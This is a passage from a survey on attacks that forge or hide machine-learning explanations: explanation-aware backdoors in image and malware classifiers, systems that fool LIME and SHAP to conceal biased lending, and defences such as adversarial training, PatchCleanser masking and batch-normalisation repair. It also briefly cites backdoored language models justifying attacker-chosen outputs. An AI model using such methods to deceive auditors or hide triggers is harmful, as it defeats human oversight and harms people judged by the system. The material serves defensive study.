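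Other researchers have extended the idea to different kinds of explanation. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) tampers with models to deceive explainers that use only inputs and outputs. *Birds look like cars* (2025) attacks image classifiers designed to be interpretable, and switches between disguise and red herring by changing the weights in the loss.

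### Malware with harmless-looking reasons

Full disguise suits images because an unchanged heat map can look reasonable next to a wrong class. Noppel and colleagues used Android malware to show that an unchanged explanation does not always look reasonable. Their classifier, based on Drebin, labels an app as malicious or benign from a list of its features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. If a backdoor made the classifier label a malicious app as benign but left the explanation unchanged, the analyst would see "benign" next to a list of reasons for calling the app malware.

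A red herring avoids the contradiction. The team chose the ten most common features of benign apps as the false explanation. The trigger was ten web addresses that were rare in the training data. Malware authors can add such addresses without affecting how the app works. The addresses need not exist, because the classifier reads the code without running it.

The data covered 129,728 apps, about a tenth of them malicious. The team trained on apps from 2014, tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, and repeated the attack ten times. With the trigger, the model labelled every malicious app as benign, and 99.9% of the top ten features in its explanations were the ones the attacker wanted. In one example, the top feature should have been the app's permission to display windows over other apps. The trigger replaced it with permission to check the network connection, which harmless apps commonly request.

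The backdoor also affected apps without the trigger:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Top ten features shared with the original explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 70.0% | – |
| With backdoor | 57.4% | 81.0% | 88.3% |

Noppel and colleagues write that the new model favours the label "benign", but its recall rose and its precision fell, which means it flags more apps than before. For every 100 malicious apps, false alarms rose from about 36 to 60. A company that knew how many false alarms to expect might notice the change, but it barely shows in a single overall score such as F1, which combines precision and recall and fell only from 0.679 to 0.672.

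### What may carry over to payments

The malware case can be extended to fraud detection only by analogy, because Noppel and colleagues did not attack a fraud model. A payment, like an app, is a record with two possible classes, and an analyst may read a short list of the fields that mattered most. Full disguise would be as useless as it is for malware. With a red herring, the trigger might be an unusual combination of amount and email provider, and the explanation would list fields typical of honest customers.

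*CatBack* (2025) describes backdoors that control only the output of models that read tables. It lists three ways to introduce one: adding poisoned records to the training data, changing the training code, or altering the finished model's parameters.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. The attack requires that gradients can pass through both the model and the explainer. A neural network with gradient maps meets this condition, but a set of decision trees does not, and TreeSHAP, one of the explainers that the retailer's fraud analysts tested, is designed for trees. Adding a web address to an app leaves its other features unchanged, while changing a payment can affect the aggregates computed from it. Because the backdoor lowers the risk score, the red herring would matter mainly for payments that reach an analyst for another reason, such as a separate rule, or in a later investigation.

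Written explanations of fraud alerts may be open to the same abuse. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models with a backdoor produced explanations that justified the output the attacker wanted.

### Behaving well only on test inputs

Someone who controls the whole system can make its explanations misleading without hiding a trigger in the model's parameters. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built systems that discriminate against real people but behave fairly whenever an explainer tests them.

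LIME and the version of SHAP they attacked treat the model as a black box. To explain a decision about a record $x$, they create many artificial variants $x'$, run the model $f$ on each, and look for a simple linear model $g$ that gives similar answers:

$$\min_g \; \sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\big[f(x') - g(x')\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The factor $\pi_x(x')$ weights each variant in the comparison, and LIME gives more weight to variants close to $x$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated models. The explanation consists of the weights that $g$ gives the fields. LIME makes its variants by adding random noise to the fields, while SHAP replaces some of the fields with values from a set of typical records.

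Many of these variants look unlike any real record. If a yes-or-no field has the value 0.37 after LIME has added noise, no applicant can have submitted it. Slack and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to tell real records from artificial ones, and combined it with two decision models:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

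The biased model $f$ decides about real people. The harmless model $\psi$ answers the explainer's test inputs, so the explanation describes $\psi$.

The team tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, statistics for 1,994 American communities, and the 1,000 German loan applications that Cartella and colleagues also used. The biased model used only race for the defendants and communities, and only gender for the loan applications. The harmless model used the size of the instalments relative to income for the loan applications, and an invented field unrelated to race for the other two datasets.

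| Data | LIME: harmless field ranked first | LIME: decisions match the biased model | SHAP: sensitive field no longer first | SHAP: decisions match the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loans | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and zero afterwards, while the invented field's weight rose from zero to 0.42.

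SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless model used two invented fields instead of one, race stopped being the top-ranked field in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. SHAP's scores have to add up to the difference between the model's output and an average output, so they tend to spread over several fields when no single one explains the decision. Its test inputs are also harder to tell from real records, according to *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022). The deceptive system applies the harmless model to every real person it mistakes for a test input, so with SHAP, about 20 of the 100 loan applicants in the test set got a different decision from the one the biased model would have given.

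The deception also depends on knowing which explainer will be used. Systems built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP fooled LIME only some of the time. Changing an explainer's settings offered less protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well with different ways of weighting the variants, and the attack on SHAP worked equally well with 5, 10 or 15 typical records.

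### When the lender is the deceiver

Slack and colleagues assume that the system's operator is the attacker, whereas in the attacks on road signs, cameras and payments the operator is the victim. They also assume that customers and regulators can query the system but cannot see how it works.

Lenders often give a rejected applicant a few standard reasons for the decision, known as reason codes. If a lender's software took these from LIME or SHAP, the method could make high instalments appear as the reason for a rejection that was based on gender. The applicant could check that the instalments were high but would have no way to tell that they had played no part in the decision. Someone who then applied for a smaller loan would be rejected again.

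The biased models in these experiments would be easy to detect without relying on their explanations. The loan model gave all men one decision and all women the other, so counting approvals by gender would expose it. An auditor could also take a real application, change only the gender and resubmit it. The altered record would probably still look real, so the biased model would process it and the decision would change. A forged explanation is more useful when a lender's bias is too slight to show up in the statistics, or when the only people checking are applicants who each see one decision. Slack and colleagues did not test a slight bias.

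A dishonest operator has even simpler options. In one method Noppel describes, the operator trains several fair models alongside the biased one and, for each decision, shows the explanation from a fair model whose decision matches. The operator could also overwrite the explanation with invented reasons. An auditor who can only query the system has trouble ruling this out, but one who can read the code would find the extra models.

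### Who could get at the model

A backdoor that controls explanations requires more access than an ordinary one. Noppel reports on a student project to create one by poisoning only the training data. This required altering every training image, with about 100 optimisation steps for each small batch, and the attack still failed if the victim used a different graphics card or processed the batches in another order. A few poisoned images in a public dataset are therefore unlikely to produce such a backdoor, although they may be enough for an ordinary one. Noppel's dissertation also presents a compromise, in which poisoned data controls the output and a separate perturbation of each input controls the explanation.

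Noppel lists more promising routes. An attacker could publish or sell a tampered model online, break into a company and replace its model, or work for a service that trains models for others. In each case, the tampered model must have the expected design and be about as accurate as an untampered one, or the victim may reject it. The attacker also needs a way to add the trigger later, either by placing a physical object in front of the camera or by compromising a program or hardware module that processes the input before it reaches the model.

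For cars, the most likely weak point is a supplier. Several carmakers may buy the same sign-recognition system, so one dishonest employee or break-in there could affect many models of car. Anyone who knew the trigger could then use it on any sign. Also forging the explanation would mainly help the attacker mislead crash investigators or software that uses heat maps to look for triggers.

Surveillance systems may be easier for an attacker to reach, because anyone can download a detector and build a product around it. An installer who picks a tampered version has no practical way to find a trigger that never appears in ordinary footage. However, Noppel and colleagues attacked classifiers, not detectors. A forged explanation would also be more useful for supporting a false face match than for hiding someone from a detector.

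Banks keep their fraud models secret, which hinders outsiders but not an employee or contractor who trains the models. Such an insider could share the trigger with accomplices and would know which explainer the analysts use. Fraudsters outside the bank can influence the training data through their own payments, particularly if nobody reports those payments as fraud, but the student project suggests this would not be enough to control the explanations.

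A lender that wants to hide discrimination has the easiest access, because it already controls the model, the explainer and the letters to applicants. None of these works reports a company or a criminal caught using a model with forged explanations. That is only mildly reassuring, since a successful forgery would look like an ordinary explanation.

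## What defends against both deceptions, and at what cost

Adversarial training was designed to protect a model's output, but it can also make explanations harder to forge. An explanation-aware version takes the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues and adds a penalty for a changed explanation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,\tilde x,y) + \lambda\, d\big(h(\tilde x;\theta),\,h(x;\theta_0)\big)\Big]$$

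Here $\tilde x$ is the image the attacker's search produces, $h$ is the explanation, and $\theta_0$ denotes the original model's parameters. When $\lambda = 0$, the explanation drops out, leaving ordinary adversarial training.

### Ordinary training against forged maps

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, tested whether the extra penalty is worthwhile. They used GradCAM to explain a network that classified 91.9% of the small CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The attacker knew each defended model's parameters and could change every colour value by up to 8/255. In the main dual attack, the attacker sought any wrong label together with a map showing a bright square. Seven people judged sample maps, and the team used their majority verdicts to decide how closely a map had to match the square to count as forged.

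The team compared three standard methods and built an explanation-aware extension of each. PGD training is the original method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises differences between the model's outputs for an image and its altered copy. MART gives more weight to images the model tends to get wrong.

The other defences came from earlier work on explanations. RAR trains on adversarial examples and penalises any change in the map, while CRC compares maps before and after random noise. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced ATEX, which trains the model to give the same output when an image moves at right angles to its gradient. This keeps the gradient pointing the same way. In the paper's own tests on pictures of clothing, the maps before and after the strongest untargeted manipulation had a rank correlation of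 0.686 with ATEX, compared with 0.536 for a smoother network alone.

The table shows the results for the dual attack. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct labels under attack | Forged maps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | – |
| PGD | 76.1% | 35.1% | 0.1% | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 96 |
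| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 95 |
| PGD, extended | 77.8% | 26.0% | 0.5% | 607 |
| TRADES, extended | 81.4% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 589 |
| MART, extended | 80.4% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 606 |
| RAR | 82.1% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 3.7% | 22.2% | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 31.1% | 120 |

The standard methods almost eliminated forged maps, although they don't use explanations during training. They also kept more labels correct than any other defence. The extensions and RAR took about six times as long per epoch. Their clean accuracy was slightly higher, so part of the difference is a trade-off between accuracy with and without an attack. ATEX and CRC did much worse under attack. They also need 200 epochs instead of ten, so ATEX would take about 42 hours on the team's computer, compared with 15 minutes for PGD training.

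When the attacker tried to forge the map while keeping the label correct, the standard methods again held forgeries to 0.3% or less. RAR and extended PGD failed almost completely, with 98% or more of the maps forged, but extended TRADES allowed only 0.2% and kept clean accuracy at 88.1%. That makes it the better choice for someone worried only about this attack, though the same model got just 3% of labels right under the dual attack.

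A defender does not need to guess which false map the attacker wants. Models that the team trained against maps highlighting one half of the image also resisted maps highlighting the other half, and attacks forged at most 1% of the maps. A model that produced the same map for every image could not be fooled this way either, but its maps would be useless. The team therefore checked the standard methods on clean images and found that the maps stayed close to the originals. Hahnemann and colleagues do not know why ordinary training works so well.

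The defences reportedly lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points, and the three standard methods lowered it by 12 to 17. TRADES lowers accuracy by 12.1 points on clean images and raises it by 31.5 on attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, TRADES is worth using only when more than about 28% of inputs are attacks. If one input in a thousand is an attack, an error under attack has to be about 380 times as harmful as an ordinary one for TRADES to be worth using.

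The study does not cover backdoors, physical patches, explainers other than GradCAM, or attacks that aim for one particular label. The team expects the findings to hold for larger images and models but did not test this because it would have taken too much computation.

### A stable map beside a wrong label

After PGD training, the dual attack still caused a wrong label in about 65% of cases, but the attacker could no longer control the map. An attacker who wanted to keep the original map left only 35.0% of labels correct and hardly changed the maps.

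Stable explanations are a problem for anyone who uses them to spot attacks. Noppel and Wressnegger point out in *SoK* that making explanations stable helps an attacker who wants them unchanged. Requiring the explanation to change whenever the output does would help an attacker who wants to make it as misleading as possible. In Hahnemann and colleagues' tests, an ordinary attack that ignored the explanation map still shifted it by 0.061 on an undefended model, but by only 0.035 after PGD training. The training therefore removed part of the shift that a reviewer might have noticed.

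The danger extends beyond images to models that classify sequences of measurements, including heart recordings. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that made such models produce wrong outputs chosen by the attacker, while the explanations stayed consistent enough to pass an audit based on them.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the explainer RTS, the second network that predicts a map in one pass, to be sensitive to attacks rather than stable. They rewarded it for giving different maps to an image and to the version altered by ADV2. Attacked images then had clearly different maps from the originals, while the maps of clean images barely changed. This restores the warning, but the team tested it on only one explainer. A strange map also shows a reviewer only that something is wrong, not the correct label.

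### Covering the patch

Adversarial training usually assumes a faint change across the whole image, but a printed patch can use any colours inside a small area. Early defences tried to find the patch or blur it away. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed that simple white-box attacks broke most of these defences, and proposed the first one with a mathematical guarantee.

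More recent filters have not solved the problem for road signs. Ma and colleagues tested three patch finders against DiffSign, their attack that disguises false signs as ordinary pictures. The attack still succeeded in 83% of cases with NAPGuard, 58% with SAC and 44% with NutNet. But with NutNet, the detector found only 4% of real signs, too few to be usable. With NAPGuard it found 97%, but the attack succeeded about as often as it had without a defence. Another program, ContraNet, checks for contradictions between what a picture means and the features a model uses. It detected the false signs only when they had no text.

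A certified defence avoids having to recognise the patch. In *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a program covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the resulting labels. It needs a set of masks such that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and the mask moves $s$ pixels at a time, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the smallest safe mask width as

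$$m = p + s - 1$$

Take a toy image of ten pixels in a row, a patch of two pixels and a step of three. The masks must then be four pixels wide:

| Mask | Pixels it covers |
|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 |
| B | 4 to 7 |
| C | 7 to 10 |

Any two neighbouring pixels fit under one of these masks. Suppose the image shows a stop sign and a patch on pixels 5 and 6 makes the classifier output "yield". The output is still "yield" with mask A or C, which leave the patch visible, but it is "stop" with mask B, which covers the patch. Because the outputs disagree, the program keeps B in place and adds each mask in turn. The patch stays covered, so every output is "stop", and the program returns "stop" even though "yield" had the majority in the first round.

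A better-designed patch might produce "yield" only under mask C and leave the other two answers at "stop". The program then keeps C and adds each of the other masks in turn. Mask B covers the patch and brings back "stop", so the answers under C disagree and the program discards "yield". No other minority label remains, so the program returns the majority answer, "stop".

An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. The defense then works against every possible patch of that size, because the correct label passes the second round and any wrong label fails when at least one mask changes the prediction. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the certified share of a test set is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

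On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% on clean images. PatchCleanser can achieve its high clean accuracy because it works with any classifier, but it takes more computation. With 36 masks, even a clean image needs 36 classifications instead of one, and more if the results disagree. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified defences to models that give an image several labels, which is closer to what a street camera has to do.

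The guarantee covers the label but not the heat map. Still, the mask that restores the correct label suggests where the patch is, and forging a GradCAM map gives an attacker no control over that clue. The patches that Subramanya and colleagues hid from GradCAM covered about 8% of the image, so a certificate for patches covering 2% would not apply to them.

### When a certificate is wrong

The proof assumes a single patch no larger than the defender expects. If the attacker instead alters pixels 2, 5 and 9 of the toy image, no single mask or pair of masks covers all three. If the remaining pixels are enough to produce "yield", every answer is "yield" and the program returns it without a second round.

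*DorPatch* (2024) describes a patch made of scattered pieces that still works when some of them are covered. The patch evaded PatchCleanser, which certified some of the wrong labels. The infrared reflections that Sato and colleagues aimed at road signs also led to false guarantees.

Neither result disproves the theorem, which does not cover such attacks. Xiang and colleagues certify only images whose correct label is known, and they do not claim to guarantee individual images in use. A car's camera has no correct label to start from, so masked copies can agree because the label is right or because the attack survives the masks. *MRCert* (2026) attempts to certify images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch. A defender can also plan for two patches or other shapes, but larger masks hide more of the real sign, and checking more masks takes longer.

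### Several explainers

Attacks on one explainer often fail on another, so a defender can combine several. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, scaled the maps from three explainers to the same total and averaged them. If $E_j$ is the map from explainer $j$, $\bar E$ is the average of $J$ maps, and $\hat E$ is an ideal map, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j-\hat E\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar E-\hat E\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j-\bar E\rVert^2$$

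The averaged map therefore has a smaller squared error than the individual maps have on average, unless all the maps are identical. Suppose a pixel's ideal score is 5 and three explainers give it 3, 5 and 10. Their squared errors average 9.7, while their mean score of 6 has a squared error of 1. Averaging still does worse here than the second explainer, which gave the ideal score. The argument also assumes that an ideal map exists.

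Rieger and Hansen then let an attacker who knew the model and all three explainers attack the average directly, using 100 images. The attack raised the averaged map's correlation with the attacker's target by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for attacks on single explainers. Averaging therefore weakens a well-informed attack but does not stop it. Noppel and colleagues trained a backdoor that controlled three explainers at once, so averaging offers even less protection against someone who can tamper with the model.

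Choosing an explainer at random for each case, and keeping the choice secret, may be more useful. In Rieger and Hansen's tests, attacks on one explainer carried over poorly to another. The drawback is that reviewers would have to learn to read several kinds of map.

### Removing a backdoor

Neither masks nor adversarial training repairs a model that someone has tampered with. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* offers a way to counter explanation-aware backdoors without retraining the model. The method involves batch normalization, a step in many image networks that brings the values inside a layer to a common scale, then multiplies them by a learned number and adds another. The researchers compared 36 tampered models with the originals and found that these learned numbers helped carry the backdoor.

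Their remedy discards the learned numbers, along with the averages stored during training. It rescales each channel $X_c$, the output of one filter, using only the mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ of the images being processed:

$$\hat X_c = \frac{X_c-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}$$

Before the repair, a trigger always produced the attacker's class. The table shows what it did afterwards.

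| Backdoor and explainer | Photographs: attacker's class | Photographs: correct | Road signs: attacker's class | Road signs: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disguise, GradCAM | 0% | 83% | 0% | 95% |
| Red herring, GradCAM | 1% | 84% | 0% | 95% |
| Full disguise, gradient map | 3% | 41% | 57% | 25% |
| Red herring, gradient map | 4% | 75% | 0% | 95% |

The repair works well against backdoors built to deceive GradCAM, and the false maps largely disappear too. It is unreliable against those built to deceive the gradient map. In the worst case, the trigger still worked more than half the time after the repair, and the model classified only a quarter of the signs correctly. The method works best on batches of more than five images, and it can't be used on a model without batch normalization, which has nothing for it to replace. The researchers found that explanation-aware backdoors work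 in such models as well, so an attacker who chooses the model's design could avoid the defence.

Fine-pruning, an older method, removes the parts of a network that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, then retrains the rest on clean data. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), it completely disabled most backdoors designed to make the network output a chosen class. Noppel and Wressnegger expected it to remove explanation-aware backdoors too, but knew of no study that had tested this.

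Fine-pruning has had mixed results on records. Pleiter and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, removed a backdoor with only a small loss of accuracy by pruning the model and retraining it on 20,000 clean records. They noted that a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether it still works, and so cannot tell when to stop pruning. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) found fine-pruning unreliable on models that look for network attacks, and the retraining alone took more computation than building a new model. A bank that suspects tampering and still has trustworthy data may do better to train a new model.

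### Checks outside the model

A second source of information can reveal a wrong output even if nobody detects the attack. A map of known signs can expose a poster that imitates a stop sign, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can show that a projected figure has no solid body. But the map may not include signs for recent roadworks, and lidar measures the shape of a speed-limit sign but not the number that an attacker has altered with tape.

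The rule for combining the sources matters as much as the sources themselves. Suppose an attack fools the camera 80% of the time, and the map is wrong about 5% of signs, independently of the attack.

| The car responds to a sign if | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either the camera or the map reports it | 4% | 81% |
| Both report it | 81% | 4% |

A carmaker can't minimise both missed signs and false detections with one rule. It could make the car respond when either camera detects a stop sign, since a miss is dangerous, but require both cameras to agree before the car obeys a sudden drop in the speed limit. A second camera helps less if both make the same mistake, which may happen when they see the same sticker.

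Checking that a sign stays in view over time is cheaper, because it needs no extra equipment. A car that requires a sign to be visible for half a second would ignore the stop sign that Nassi and colleagues flashed on a billboard for an eighth of a second. At 30 mph, the wait leaves the car almost seven metres less in which to brake. A printed poster easily passes the check, and much of the protection is lost in cars that store a sign after a brief detection.

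An attacker can also target the second channel. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo vision, which judges distance by comparing the images from two cameras. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object that appears $q$ pixels further to one side in one image than in the other is at the distance

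$$Z = \frac{fB}{q}$$

With $f = 1{,}000$ and $B = 0.3$ metres, a shift of 15 pixels corresponds to a distance of 20 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 15 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 30 pixels and put the object at 10 metres.

The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. A small pattern in the right place can cause the error, and so can an ordinary striped fence. Their remedies for conventional software make it recognise repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match. For AI models, they change how the models respond to such patterns. The team tested these remedies in simulation and on a real vehicle.

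A second sensor is still useful despite this result, since an attacker would have to fool both sensors at the same moment and in compatible ways. But if the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, the second sensor also gives the attacker another way to make it brake.

Outside checks are simpler for payments and faces. A bank can ask the cardholder to confirm a payment, which works unless the thief also controls the cardholder's phone. An investigator can check a suspect's whereabouts at the time of the crime before making an arrest. Such checks take time and annoy honest people, but they do not depend on the classifier or its explanation. Driving models that act on written words need a further safeguard, because they must distinguish genuine notices from an attacker's commands.

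### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats the three kinds of system very differently. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. It lists adversarial examples and data or model poisoning among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. It sets no maximum attack success rate and does not mention forged explanations, although its broader wording on attempts to alter a system's outputs might cover them.

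The Act lists remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted face, as a high-risk use, but not systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, as some door locks do. For remote identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. This adds a check outside the model, but two people who rely on the same forged heat map could make the same mistake.

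The Act also classes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The robustness duty can therefore apply to the model that decides on a loan but not to the one that screens payments. Banks still have a reason to protect their fraud models, because they bear many of the losses from fraud.

Under the original text, the duties on these listed uses were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check the current timetable.

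Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules, and future vehicle legislation must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. Carmakers must already manage cybersecurity risks under UN Regulation No. 155. Since July 2024, all new cars in the EU have also needed intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras, maps or both to tell the driver the speed limit. The driver can override it. The law doesn't set a test for how well this function must withstand a deliberately altered sign.
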